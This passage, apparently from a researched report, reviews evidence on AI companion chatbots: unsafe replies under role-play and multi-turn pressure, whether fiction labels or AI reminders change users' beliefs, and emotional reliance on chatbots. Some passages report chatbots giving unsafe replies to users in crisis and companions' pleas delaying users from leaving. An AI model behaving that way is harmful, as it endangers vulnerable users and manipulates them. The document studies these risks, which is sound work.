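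Roles that aren't meant to entertain can also make a chatbot less safe. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) found that plain ChatGPT was often safer than models instructed to act as a counselor. The paper attributes this to the counselor's manner, such as asking open-ended questions and reflecting feelings, taking priority over the model's general safety training. If so, a company trying to help users could make its chatbot less safe by giving it a therapist's role.

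*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from the Singapore study, tested ten models in the same companion roles across 1,300 situations. In each conversation, a simulated user pressed the model toward a particular harm. The average rate of unsafe conversations ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B, so the choice of model can make an elevenfold difference even when the companion's character and users are the same.

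In these tests, the share of conversations that became unsafe rose from 9.8% at one turn to 28.1% at seven. Liao, Li and colleagues used a simulated user that was trying to produce a failure and had more chances in a longer conversation, which may explain the apparent contradiction with *Persistent Personas?*. A test that stops at the first reply will miss most of these failures, since 84% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations were still safe at that point.

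### Other explanations for the gap

These products differ in audience size as well as in label. In the comparison by Brewster and colleagues, the median general assistant had about 152 million visits a month, and the median companion had 1.8 million. A company with a large audience can usually afford more safety staff and has more to lose from a scandal. Money can't fully explain the difference, because Character.AI also had over 100 million monthly visits, but it could explain a good part of it among smaller apps.

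Product design could also explain the failures. A companion that habitually agrees with its user is pleasant most of the time but dangerous when the user is planning suicide. Its maker might have built it that way however the product was labeled. Liao, Lim and colleagues say they can't determine from their data whether instructions, training, product design or something else caused the failures they found.

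Researchers normally separate causes like these by changing one and keeping the rest the same. Zhao's and Li's teams showed that this works for the model and the role, but it doesn't work for the label, because renaming an app doesn't change its replies. An entertainment label can make replies less safe only by affecting what people do, for example if managers decide that a product for amusement doesn't need a self-harm policy. Eight of the 15 companions had no such policy, which is consistent with this explanation, but a small company might also lack one because nobody had got around to writing it.

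The test accounts differ from real users too. Most were new, and the people or models behind them followed a script, often one written to provoke a failure. The share of real conversations that go wrong is probably much lower than the failure rate in these tests, because most users aren't in crisis. For users who are, the tests could understate the risk, because a new account has no history of months of affectionate conversation. The simulated users in the Singapore study also used some Singlish, the local form of English, which models trained mainly for American or European users may handle less well.

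The products also change quickly. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the research, reports that newer versions respond much better than older ones when a simulated teenager mentions suicide explicitly, but still have problems detecting and responding to risk. Brewster's team finished its analysis in July 2025, before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors.

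## Experiments on whether people discount what is labeled fiction

Lighter rules for fiction assume that the audience doesn't rely on what an invented character says. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption on readers of short stories and found little support for it. Their findings are harder to apply to companion chatbots, because chatbots reply to their users.

Character.AI tells users in a notice that they are talking to an AI, that what it says is fiction, and that it may be wrong, so they shouldn't rely on it. A person can accept any one of these messages without the others, so an experiment on one doesn't settle whether another works. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash knows that it is an AI and may still believe every word. People also know that a weather forecast may be wrong without thinking of it as fiction, and a crime novel's street names are often right even though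 the story is made up.

### The same story as fact and as fiction

The cleanest way to test a fiction label is to keep the story the same and change only the label. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, did this in four experiments on undergraduates. Three of the experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a story from a nonfiction bestseller in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Some students read it as a newspaper report, while others read that it came from a fiction magazine and that "resemblance to real persons and places is of course coincidental".

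The students then answered questions about topics in the story, such as how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised. The first experiment had 97 students. The third had 274 and added a label even further from fact, which presented the murder as a doctor's dream. Across the full groups, the label did not reliably change what the students believed or how absorbed they had felt.

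But many of the students did not register the label. In the third experiment, 91 students were wrong about whether the events had happened, although the label appeared on every page. Across the experiments, the most common mistake was to take fiction for fact. Among students who got it right, the label sometimes affected their judgments. In the second experiment, with 69 students, those who knew they had read nonfiction were more inclined to restrict patients' freedom than those who knew they had read fiction. But in the first experiment, the one clear difference was in the opposite direction, as fiction readers thought violence more likely.

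In their fourth experiment, Green and Brock tried to make sure students noticed the label by having them circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before reading, then telling them the correct answer. The story, "Two Were Left", was about a boy and his dog who are starving on an ice floe and might each eat the other. Eighty-four students read it as fiction and 81 as nonfiction, and only one of the 84 later got the label wrong. Students who read the story agreed more with statements about loyalty and friendship than those who read an unrelated story or none, averaging 4.75 versus 4.50 on a seven-point scale. The label again made no difference to how much readers agreed.

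A quarter of a point is a small shift, and experiments with groups of about 80 can easily miss a small difference between labels. The results therefore support the view that a fiction label has little effect, but they can't rule out a small one. The readers also may not have made a mistake. Someone who values loyalty a little more after reading a story about a loyal dog hasn't confused fiction with fact, and people give this kind of change as one reason for reading novels.

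### Why absorbed readers don't argue

Green and Brock explain these results by what they call *transportation*, a state in which attention, mental images and feelings all focus on the events of a story. They propose three ways it might change beliefs. Absorbed readers may argue less with what they read, the events may feel more like personal experience, and readers may grow fond of the characters and so give their views more weight.

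To test the first of these, the researchers asked students in the second experiment to reread the murder story and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about four passages on average, and the less absorbed half circled more than ten. But noticing false details could also be what kept some readers from becoming absorbed.

The fourth experiment gives better evidence because Green and Brock manipulated how absorbed the students were. They told some students to look for words too difficult for a fourth grader (about age ten). These students reported less absorption, and their beliefs were slightly less in line with the story (4.65, against 4.86 for students who read it normally). Knowing that the story was fiction did not have this effect.

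Green and Appel's (2024) review still lists reduced resistance to persuasion among the likely effects of being absorbed in a story.

A companion chatbot seems able to influence its user through all three routes, especially fondness for the character. But Green and Brock limited their theory to stories that many people can read, excluding personal stories that one person tells another. A chatbot's user also has to write the next line, which might keep her at a distance from the story, as the hunt for difficult words might, or draw her further in.

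### Fiction is not the same as fake

One possible reason for the label's weak effect is that people don't take "fiction" to mean "false". Appel and Maleckar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, describe an earlier survey in which students neither agreed nor disagreed that readers should assume information in fiction is untrue. Appel and Maleckar then compared fiction with a *fake* story, an untrue story that somebody has presented as true.

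First, 135 students said what they would expect from a news story, a fictional story and a fake one. Then 186 adults from a British online panel read either a short version of "Murder at the Mall" under one of three labels or an unrelated story. The study measured how dangerous these readers thought psychiatric patients were. Higher numbers in the table mean more trust, more absorption and a stronger belief that these patients are dangerous.

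| Label | Expected trustworthiness (1–5) | Expected absorption (1–5) | Belief that patients are dangerous (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News or nonfiction | 4.15 | 3.50 | 4.79 |
| Fiction | 2.71 | 4.23 | 4.94 |
| Fake | 1.70 | 2.79 | 4.46 |
| Unrelated story | not asked | not asked | 3.90 |

The students expected fiction to be much less trustworthy than news, so they understood the label, but they also expected it to be more absorbing. If both expectations affect how people read, the first would weaken a story's influence and the second would strengthen it, which may be why fiction changed beliefs about as much as nonfiction did. Only the label "fake" lowered both expectations, and the story had less influence under that label than under "fiction". Even so, people told the story was fake thought patients were more dangerous than people who had read something else did.

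Each label had only about 40 readers, and the evidence that absorption explains the gap between the fiction and fake labels is borderline. But the result suggests that when a companion company tells users to treat everything as fiction, it may lower their trust while also encouraging them to settle in and enjoy themselves.

The license number Emilie gave Pennsylvania's investigator was closer to what Appel and Maleckar call "fake" than to what they call "fiction", because it was untrue but presented as true. If their results carry over to chatbots, a notice that the number was false would have done more to make people discount it than the general notice that Emilie was fictional.

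### Warnings about errors in stories

"This may be wrong" sounds like a stronger warning than "this is fiction" because it names what the reader should look out for. *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006) tested such a warning on stories with planted factual mistakes. For example, a character might call the Atlantic the world's largest ocean. Students read the stories and later took a general-knowledge test, which measured how often they gave a story's mistake as their answer.

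In the first experiment, warning students that the stories contained errors did not reduce the number they repeated. In the second, every student got the warning, and some of the stories were written at a sixth-grade level to leave students more attention for checking facts. That didn't help either. In the third, students had to press a key each time they spotted an error. This reduced the number they repeated, but Dreyer (2013), summarizing the study in *Research Bulletin*, reports that they still repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed.

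Marsh and Fazio conclude that readers don't check fiction for accuracy on their own but can if something reminds them at each point. However, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) found in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors* that a reminder that pointed readers toward the errors could backfire.

Warnings work somewhat better outside fiction, at least when they are specific. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) concerns how information people believed keeps affecting their reasoning after they learn it is wrong. A detailed warning about this effect reduced it but did not eliminate it. A general reminder that people don't always check facts before publishing them helped less.

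The line above a chat box is this kind of general warning. It stays the same whether the character is describing a castle or a dose of heart medicine. Marsh and Fazio's results suggest it would help more if it appeared beside the sentence about the dose. *Walters v. OpenAI* fits this pattern, since the journalist had a specific reason for doubt as well as the general warnings.

This research may not apply to medical advice, because someone deciding whether to stop taking a drug has far more reason to be careful than a student, who loses nothing by misnaming an ocean on a test. General theories of persuasion predict that people examine a message more closely when it affects them personally. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) describes an early experiment on fiction that seemed to support this prediction, in which students were harder to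 persuade when a story took place at their own university. Later experimenters couldn't reproduce the result, however, and a story's setting is a weak test of personal stakes compared with a decision about one's own heart medicine.

### What readers believe two weeks later

In their own experiment, Appel and Richter studied the effect of time. They had 81 people, mostly psychology and education students in Cologne, read either a control story or a 19-page story called "The Kidnapping". In "The Kidnapping", a student's abduction turns out to be a prank, and the characters make 16 claims about the real world, half of them false. In one version, a character explains that exercise strengthens the heart and lungs, and in the other, that it weakens them. All 23 readers in a pilot test had recognized the story as fiction.

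Half the participants rated their agreement with such claims right after reading, and the other half two weeks later. Compared with people who had read the control story, those who read false claims held their true beliefs less strongly, by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks. Reading true claims made no significant difference at either time.

Psychologists call this growth a *sleeper effect*. The usual explanation is that people remember a claim for longer than they remember where it came from. Someone who reads in a story that exercise is bad for the heart may at first discount the claim because of its source. Two weeks later she remembers the claim but not the story, so she no longer has a reason to doubt it. Appel and Richter didn't test this explanation. They suggest testing it by reminding people of the source when they state their beliefs.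 If the explanation is right, the effect should disappear.

The growth is less certain than the effect itself. Different people answered at the two times, with only 29 readers of "The Kidnapping" in each group, and the change from 0.34 to 0.61 could by itself be chance. Appel and Richter's statistical evidence is a widening gap between false and true claims, which came partly from a slight rise in agreement with the true ones. A safer conclusion is that the influence of the false claims didn't fade.

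That is still a problem for a notice in a chat window. If Juniper tells a user that an herb is safe to take with his blood-pressure pills, the notice is on the screen while he reads the answer, but not two weeks later when he is in a shop and half remembers that the herb is fine. Seeing the notice every day may help regular users remember where they got the idea, or they may have stopped noticing it.

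### What reviews of many experiments found

Single experiments with a few dozen readers per group can mislead, so researchers combine them in a *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary of many studies. In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined 37 results covering 7,376 people and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that match it. A correlation of 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one, so stories change beliefs, but not by much.

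According to The Decision Lab's *Can stories change us?*, true stories had a statistically significant effect on beliefs, but fictional ones did not. The article also cites a review by Dubourg and Baumard, who concluded that, until there is clearer evidence, people should assume fiction doesn't change beliefs. *Amazing but true*, a study of how readers respond to truth labels, likewise suggests that people rely more on stories they think are factual when they update their beliefs about the world.

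This is the best evidence that people do discount fiction, and it deserves some weight. But this meta-analysis compares different stories used by different researchers. If the true stories were more moving, or dealt with subjects on which people change their minds more easily, they would be more persuasive whatever their label. Also, one effect can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two don't differ significantly. Green and Brock avoided both problems by putting two labels on the same story, though they had far fewer readers. Together the studies are consistent with a modest discount, but they give little support to the idea that readers disregard what they find in fiction.

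A newer and larger review compares programs by their makers' intent, which is closer to the entertainment label in the law. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on radio, television and film, with 24,380 participants in total. Some programs mainly aimed to entertain, while governments, charities or researchers had designed others to change what people think or do. The review found no significant difference in influence between the two kinds, so people evidently still learn from programs made mainly to entertain.

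The review also covers behavior, which most of the reading experiments do not. Audiences were more likely to act in line with what they had watched or heard than people who saw nothing or something unrelated, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ). Effects after a delay were about as large as immediate ones, which is better evidence that the effects last than that they grow. Effects were smaller in ordinary settings than in laboratories and online studies, so the reading experiments may make people look more suggestible than they are.

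The experimenters mostly measured general beliefs that a reader could take from a story, and a reader can keep such a belief while knowing that the plot is invented. The results therefore don't mean that people mistake stories for real life. Readers of "The Kidnapping" probably knew that it was fiction. Likewise, a user of Juniper may know that her tea shop isn't real and still remember what she said about aspirin.

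With a companion, though, it is not always clear what belongs to the plot. "I missed you today" is part of Juniper's story, but it is also addressed to someone who really was away. The reading experiments have no equivalent, because nothing in "Murder at the Mall" is about the student reading it.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Legislators have chosen to require the message "this is an AI". New York and California both require companies to repeat it during conversations, though California's rule applies only to users known to be minors. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argued in February 2026 that such reminders may be useless or even harmful.

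The researchers give two main reasons why reminding people that they are talking to a chatbot may be ineffective or harmful. First, people who use companion chatbots mostly know what they are talking to. In a statement published in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius calls it a mistake to expect much protection from reminders for "users who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". Second, The Independent explains that someone who is already upset may feel worse when told that the chatbot they are confiding in is fundamentally separate from them. The researchers are most concerned about people who are already isolated.

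The first reason is strong but limited. A message can't correct a mistake the user hasn't made, and Sewell Setzer apparently knew that Daenerys was a character. The goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues also supports this reason, since participants presumably knew they were talking to a machine and its pleas still delayed them. But the experiment had no comparison group who thought they were talking to a person, so it can't show how much difference knowing made.

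The claim about harm is more speculative. *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* is an opinion piece, and it bases its prediction of distress on what lonely people are like, not on measurements of how reminders affected them. The prediction is plausible, but plausible predictions about vulnerable people have often been wrong, and the paper doesn't estimate how many users would be hurt or how badly.

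Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts, and they want research on when to send or withhold them. According to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, they also want to know how the wording matters and how reminders affect the growth of emotional dependence. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reports that they are concerned about periodic reminders in particular.

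The case for reminders is stronger than this debate implies. Some users are unsure, as Character.AI's help page for them suggests, and children may be less sure than adults. The message corrects a mistake for these users, and repeating it makes sense because the character may contradict it.

A reminder could also work on someone who already knows the information in it. In Green and Brock's fourth experiment, an unrelated task made a story less absorbing and less persuasive, and Marsh and Fazio's readers became more careful only when they had to stop and judge the text as they read. A notice that interrupts a three-hour conversation and suggests a break might help for the same reason, but that would support interruptions in general rather than AI notices in particular. It would also be consistent with the researchers' worry, because an interruption that makes the conversation less absorbing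 for one user may come at the worst moment for another.

People may be entitled to know that they are talking to a machine even if knowing doesn't make them safer. This argument rests on honesty, so an experiment on attachment could not refute it. But it supports a clear notice at the start better than one every few hours, and it doesn't justify relaxing other safeguards because a company has posted the notice.

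### How to test a fiction notice on attached users

The participants in the reading experiments were mostly students, reading a story they had not chosen about characters they didn't know, so the experiments can't show how a fiction notice affects someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year. Long use might make the notice more effective, because the user has seen the character forget things and contradict itself. Or it might make the notice useless, because the user has learned to ignore it and trusts the character more than she trusts the company.

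A company with a large companion app could test the effect of these labels at fairly low cost. It would recruit adults who had used the app for at least six months, exclude anyone in crisis, and measure how much participants relied on their companion. It would then randomly assign them to one of four groups for two months: the AI notice alone, the AI notice with "this is fiction", the AI notice with "this may be wrong", or all three. Every group would see the AI notice because the law may require it. This design would let researchers separate the effect of each added message, which they can't do by studying Character.AI's present notice because it combines all three.

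The main measure should be what people do. Each companion would make a few harmless suggestions that are easy to check, such as trying a particular breathing exercise or looking up a free event at the library. It would also make some trivial false claims, which the researchers would correct at the end of the study. They would count how many users acted on the suggestions and how many believed the claims, on the same day and two weeks later. They would also ask users what the notice said to find out whether they had read it, which mattered a good deal in Green and Brock's work.

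The study would need to be larger than most of the experiments on stories. If 30% of users normally followed a suggestion and a notice cut this to 20%, researchers would need about 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, or about 1,200 across four groups. They would also have to count users who quit partway through, because a notice that drove away the most attached users would otherwise seem to have reduced their attachment.

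People's responses to harmless suggestions only imperfectly predict their responses to dangerous ones. They may try a breathing exercise suggested by a character they would never trust about medicine. But no ethics board should let a chatbot give people bad medical advice to see whether they follow it, so researchers would have to ask about such cases hypothetically or study records of past conversations.

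The same study could test Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's prediction if it measured loneliness and distress every week and an independent monitor could stop the study. Another group of users could receive the AI notice only at the start of a conversation. If they felt better than users who received it at intervals, and were no more likely to act on what their companions told them, the case for periodic reminders to adults would be weak. If the notices changed nothing, including how much people trusted the character, a company could no longer cite its fiction notice as a reason to expect that users won't rely on what they read.

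## Studies of people who rely emotionally on chatbots

Until a company runs an experiment like that, evidence about attached users has to come from surveys, recorded or donated chats, and trials lasting about a month. The researchers did not vary a product's label, but they did learn how far people's use of a chatbot can depart from its stated purpose, and sometimes from their own reason for trying it.

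### What children and teenagers do with chatbots

Much of what children type to companion apps is make-believe. The family-safety company Aura categorized their messages in *Kids and AI* (2025). Sexual or romantic role-play made up 36%, creative or imaginative exchanges 23%, and homework help 13%. Another 21% concerned emotional health, advice or friendship, and 6% concerned personal information. An entertainment label therefore fits nearly three-fifths of the messages, but it poorly describes the roughly one-fifth about emotional health, advice or friendship.

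Aura's findings on children aged 8 to 17 came from a continuing study with more than 300 families and six months of data from more than 10,000 users of its app. Aura sells parental controls, so it benefits when parents are alarmed, and it announced the findings under the headline *Kids Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Sex and Romance* (2025). Its customers are also unusual because they had already decided to monitor their children.

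*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with six Aura employees among its nine authors, reports less alarming results. It covers what 3,363 young people typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025, with everything one child typed into one app on one day counted as a single record. In 62% of these records the child used the AI as a tool, while 15% included sexual role-play and 8% romantic role-play. The two sets of results are compatible, because Aura's percentages cover companion apps and the paper also covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. Role-play was more common on companion apps and among younger users.

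Aura also says children's messages to companions average 163 words, compared with 12 for a text to a friend. This figure is harder to believe, because messages to AI apps in the paper averaged about 9 words, and the highest average was 124. Aura may have counted a whole day's typing as one message.

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend heavily on what counts as a companion. In April and May 2025, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72% had used one. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) quotes the survey's definition, "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which could include ChatGPT and Claude. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the survey, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with the language models behind them.

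The same survey found that about a third of teenage companion users had discussed something important with an AI instead of a person. That result doesn't depend much on the definition of a companion, because a teenager who mistakes ChatGPT for one has still discussed something important with a chatbot. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* suggests that teenagers may first use companions for entertainment or out of curiosity. A newer survey by the group, *Inaugural Annual Study on AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), found that 86% of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 use AI, nearly a quarter of them every day.

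### People who came for entertainment

Character.AI calls itself an entertainment platform, and most of its users would probably agree if they had to choose one word. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,131 American adults who used the site whether their main reason was companionship, entertainment, productivity or curiosity. Only 11.8% chose companionship.

The researchers then asked people to describe in their own words their relationship with the chatbot they used most. This time 51.0% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among those who had given entertainment as their main reason, 53% did.

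Someone can visit mainly for the stories and still make a friend there, so the two answers are consistent. But a company that asked only the first question would conclude that about one in eight users wanted a companion, when about half described having one.

The team also collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 of the participants. Of the chats that entertainment users donated, 80% included emotional support and 79% included romance. These percentages need more caution because a love scene may be part of a plot, as the researchers point out, and participants chose which chats to donate. Two of the results are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports at least one companion-like conversation for 93% of all donors, but for only 48% of donors whose main reason for using chatbots wasn't companionship. Both could be true only if the great majority of donors used chatbots mainly for companionship,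 which is unlikely given the survey.

Among the conversations in which users disclosed the most about themselves, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent", evidently wanting one despite understanding that it would be pretend.

People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. This may be *self-selection*, where people who choose a product already differ from those who don't. If lonely people are more likely to choose Juniper, her users will be lonelier than average even if she does them some good. Zhang and colleagues did find that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI.

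### Relationships that began with ordinary tasks

People also form attachments to products not sold as companions. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. The partner was ChatGPT or another OpenAI system in 36.7% of posts, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%. Replika users have their own forum, which may explain part of the difference.

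In 10.2% of the posts, the writer had become attached without meaning to, most often while using the chatbot for work or other practical tasks. In 6.5%, the writer had deliberately looked for a companion. Five out of six posts didn't say how the relationship began. Among those that did, about 40% described a deliberate start, so the researchers overstate their result when they conclude that such relationships rarely begin intentionally.

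The stories may also slightly flatter their writers. Members face a lot of mockery, and the researchers observe that describing their love as unplanned presents them as rational people who made a discovery. The researchers used Claude to sort the posts, and its results agreed only moderately with those of a second model.

A more representative survey also suggests that using AI for companionship is common outside companion apps. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults about the previous year. A third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support. Of those, 68% had used a general assistant and only 5% a product designed for companionship. *Digital Companionship* (2025) likewise describes a "surprising overlap" in the personalities and mental health of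 ChatGPT and Replika users.

These findings suggest that a label would have a limited effect even if everyone believed it. A person who opens ChatGPT to rewrite an angry email and ends up talking about a failing marriage didn't choose a companion app, so they won't see a notice that appears only on those apps.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

A randomized trial can separate a chatbot's effects on people from differences in who chooses to use it, which surveys can't do, at least for whatever the researchers assign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation: anything the person liked, a set personal topic, or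 a set impersonal topic such as how historical events shaped technology. The personal topics imitated the use of a companion chatbot, and the impersonal ones the use of an assistant.

The assigned conditions made only small differences. After allowing for time spent, people assigned personal topics ended the month slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People who used either voice were a little less lonely and dependent than people who typed, though the advantage faded with longer use. Impersonal topics were not clearly safer. Among people who talked longest, those assigned impersonal topics were more dependent than those who chose their own.

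Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, and socialized less with other people. But participants chose how long to continue past five minutes, so loneliness may have caused the longer sessions. Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out a seasonal change.

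*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another result from the same trial. Participants said at the start and the end whether they would rather confide in a person or an AI.

| Assigned conversation | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | Fell 10.3% | Rose 11.6% |
| Any topic | Fell 5.4% | Rose 9.5% |
| Impersonal topics | Little change | Little change |

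The people who became most willing to confide in an AI also scored lower on dependence. Both can be true because the dependence scale measured distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, and someone can get into the habit of taking problems to ChatGPT without missing it over a weekend. For the safety of its advice, that habit may matter more than distress or felt need. However, willingness to confide is only a stated preference, and people may not act on it.

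Shi and colleagues want chatbots to tell users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support. Such a notice would at least depend on what the user is doing, but the trial did not test it.

### A trial that varied the chatbot's warmth

After their survey, Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week trial in which the same 2,028 adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. They varied how much the chatbot sought a relationship through humor, simulated emotion and interest in the user. They used an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and identified a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this behavior. They made the model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction as it wrote. The five versions ranged from −1 (coldest) through 0 (unaltered) to +1 (warmest).

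The researchers also assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British politics. The table shows the average effect of each change, in points on a 100-point scale.

| | Warm models compared with cold ones | Emotional topics compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
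| Sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The AI's warmth had more effect than the topic on what people thought the AI was, but the topic had more effect on how much they relied on it. The topic's effect on reliance is partly unsurprising, because the reliance questions were about taking problems to the AI and acting on its advice, and a chat about tax policy gives people little to act on. Still, the results suggest that persuading users to think of a product as a tool or a story could leave much of their reliance in place if they keep discussing their troubles with it.

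On average, participants still considered the AI more a tool than a friend, and most did not believe that AI is conscious. At the end, the researchers offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time, and 44% accepted. People who had used the AI for a month were twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a separate group who had used it once.

At first, participants found warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Meanwhile, participants grew sadder about ending conversations, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The team classified 23% of participants as coming to want the AI more while liking it less.

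Four weeks with a warm model neither measurably improved nor measurably damaged participants' emotional or social health compared with a cold one. People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once. The researchers therefore suspect that the people who discussed emotional matters missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm. Participants were mostly ordinary adults in a monitored study, so the result offers little reassurance about isolated or suicidal users.

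### Character.AI users a year later

A month is short compared with the relationships people describe on Reddit, many of which had lasted more than six months. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and heard from 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of those 439 had stopped using chatbots.

Among the 331 who continued, the number who described the chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). People who had used the site more intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers controlled for their original purpose. Some people apparently became attached through using the site, regardless of why they first came.

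People who kept using chatbots heavily also had slightly lower well-being. Differences in time spent with other people in person accounted for most of this link. Heavy users saw others less, and people who saw others less felt worse. This is consistent with chatbots replacing time with friends. But the researchers measured later use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from friends first and then turned to chatbots.

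The follow-up also lost 63% of the original participants, nearly all because they were no longer active on the website where they had been recruited. The heaviest and happiest users were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for differences like these but couldn't correct for any they hadn't measured.

### Grief after an update

Companies sometimes change a companion chatbot for all users at once, which creates a rough natural experiment. In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika. Users complained that their companions had turned cold overnight, and some described the change as a bereavement. Moderators of a Replika forum posted details of suicide-prevention services. The next month, Luka restored the feature for existing users.

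Few of these people can have thought that Replika was a person, since their complaint was that a company had altered its software.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and then brought the older model back. About 17% of the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI posts were about updates and loss. One member wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him", and said of the time without him, "I felt like a good friend had died".

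Such posts don't show how common the grief was, because people who didn't mind an update had little reason to write about it. Some of the anger may also have been about losing a paid feature. Kirk and colleagues call reports of this kind circumstantial, which seems right.

A defender of lighter rules could also say that readers have always wept over invented characters, and nobody concludes that novels are dangerous. That is a good answer to anyone who treats grief as a sign of confusion or harm, because a person can know that a character is invented and be deeply moved by it without being harmed.

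But being moved by a character is different from relying on it. The member who compared the loss to a friend's death also said that the companion had helped more than any therapist and was helping to set up a mental health journal. People who cry over a novel don't usually rely on its characters for help with their treatment. This member relied on the companion while knowing exactly what it was, and Sewell Setzer's journal suggests that he did too.

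Understanding how a chatbot works doesn't necessarily make people less attached to it, either. Another member regularly asked a companion called Wren about its code and the probabilities behind its answers, and said this openness had made their feelings stronger. A participant interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) suspected that a companion's displays of need were partly the platform's way of encouraging more chat. The participant still began to imagine time from the companion's point of view, as passing only when the two of them talked.

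### Relief, and users who stay detached

Some of this reliance helps people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, including over a week of use. It helped more than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger. Feeling heard seemed to explain the effect. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

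On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 25.4% of posts described a clear overall benefit and 3.0% overall harm, while 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependence. A forum for people who love their AI companions will attract those with good experiences, so the ratio of benefit to harm is weak evidence about users in general, but individual accounts still deserve attention. One member with borderline personality disorder, who is exhausted by conversation with people, found that talking to a companion left more energy for human friends.

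These benefits are a reason not to ban companions, but they also suggest that users take the replies at least partly seriously.

Many people seem to keep their role-play separate from their lives. In the first Character.AI study, nearly half of the entertainment users described their favorite chatbot without mentioning friendship or support, and about a quarter of those who answered the follow-up had stopped using it. In the British trial, 14% of participants liked the AI more over time without becoming sadder at parting from it. Even in forums about companions, people often discuss other things. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) examined 5,504 posts from eight Reddit communities and found that only 45% concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot, although the search had favored words about attachment.

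Researchers can't easily identify people who rely emotionally on chatbots by asking them. One user may call a chatbot entertainment because they are embarrassed to admit to a friendship with it, and another may write "my best friend" as a joke. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) warns that people's recollections may be biased and miss long-term effects. Chat records don't depend on memory, but a declaration of love looks the same in them whether the user is confessing it or writing a scene.

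The studies probably undercount detached users as well. Both Character.AI surveys admitted only people who had used the site for over a month and talked to at least three of its chatbots, which excluded anyone who tried it briefly and stopped.
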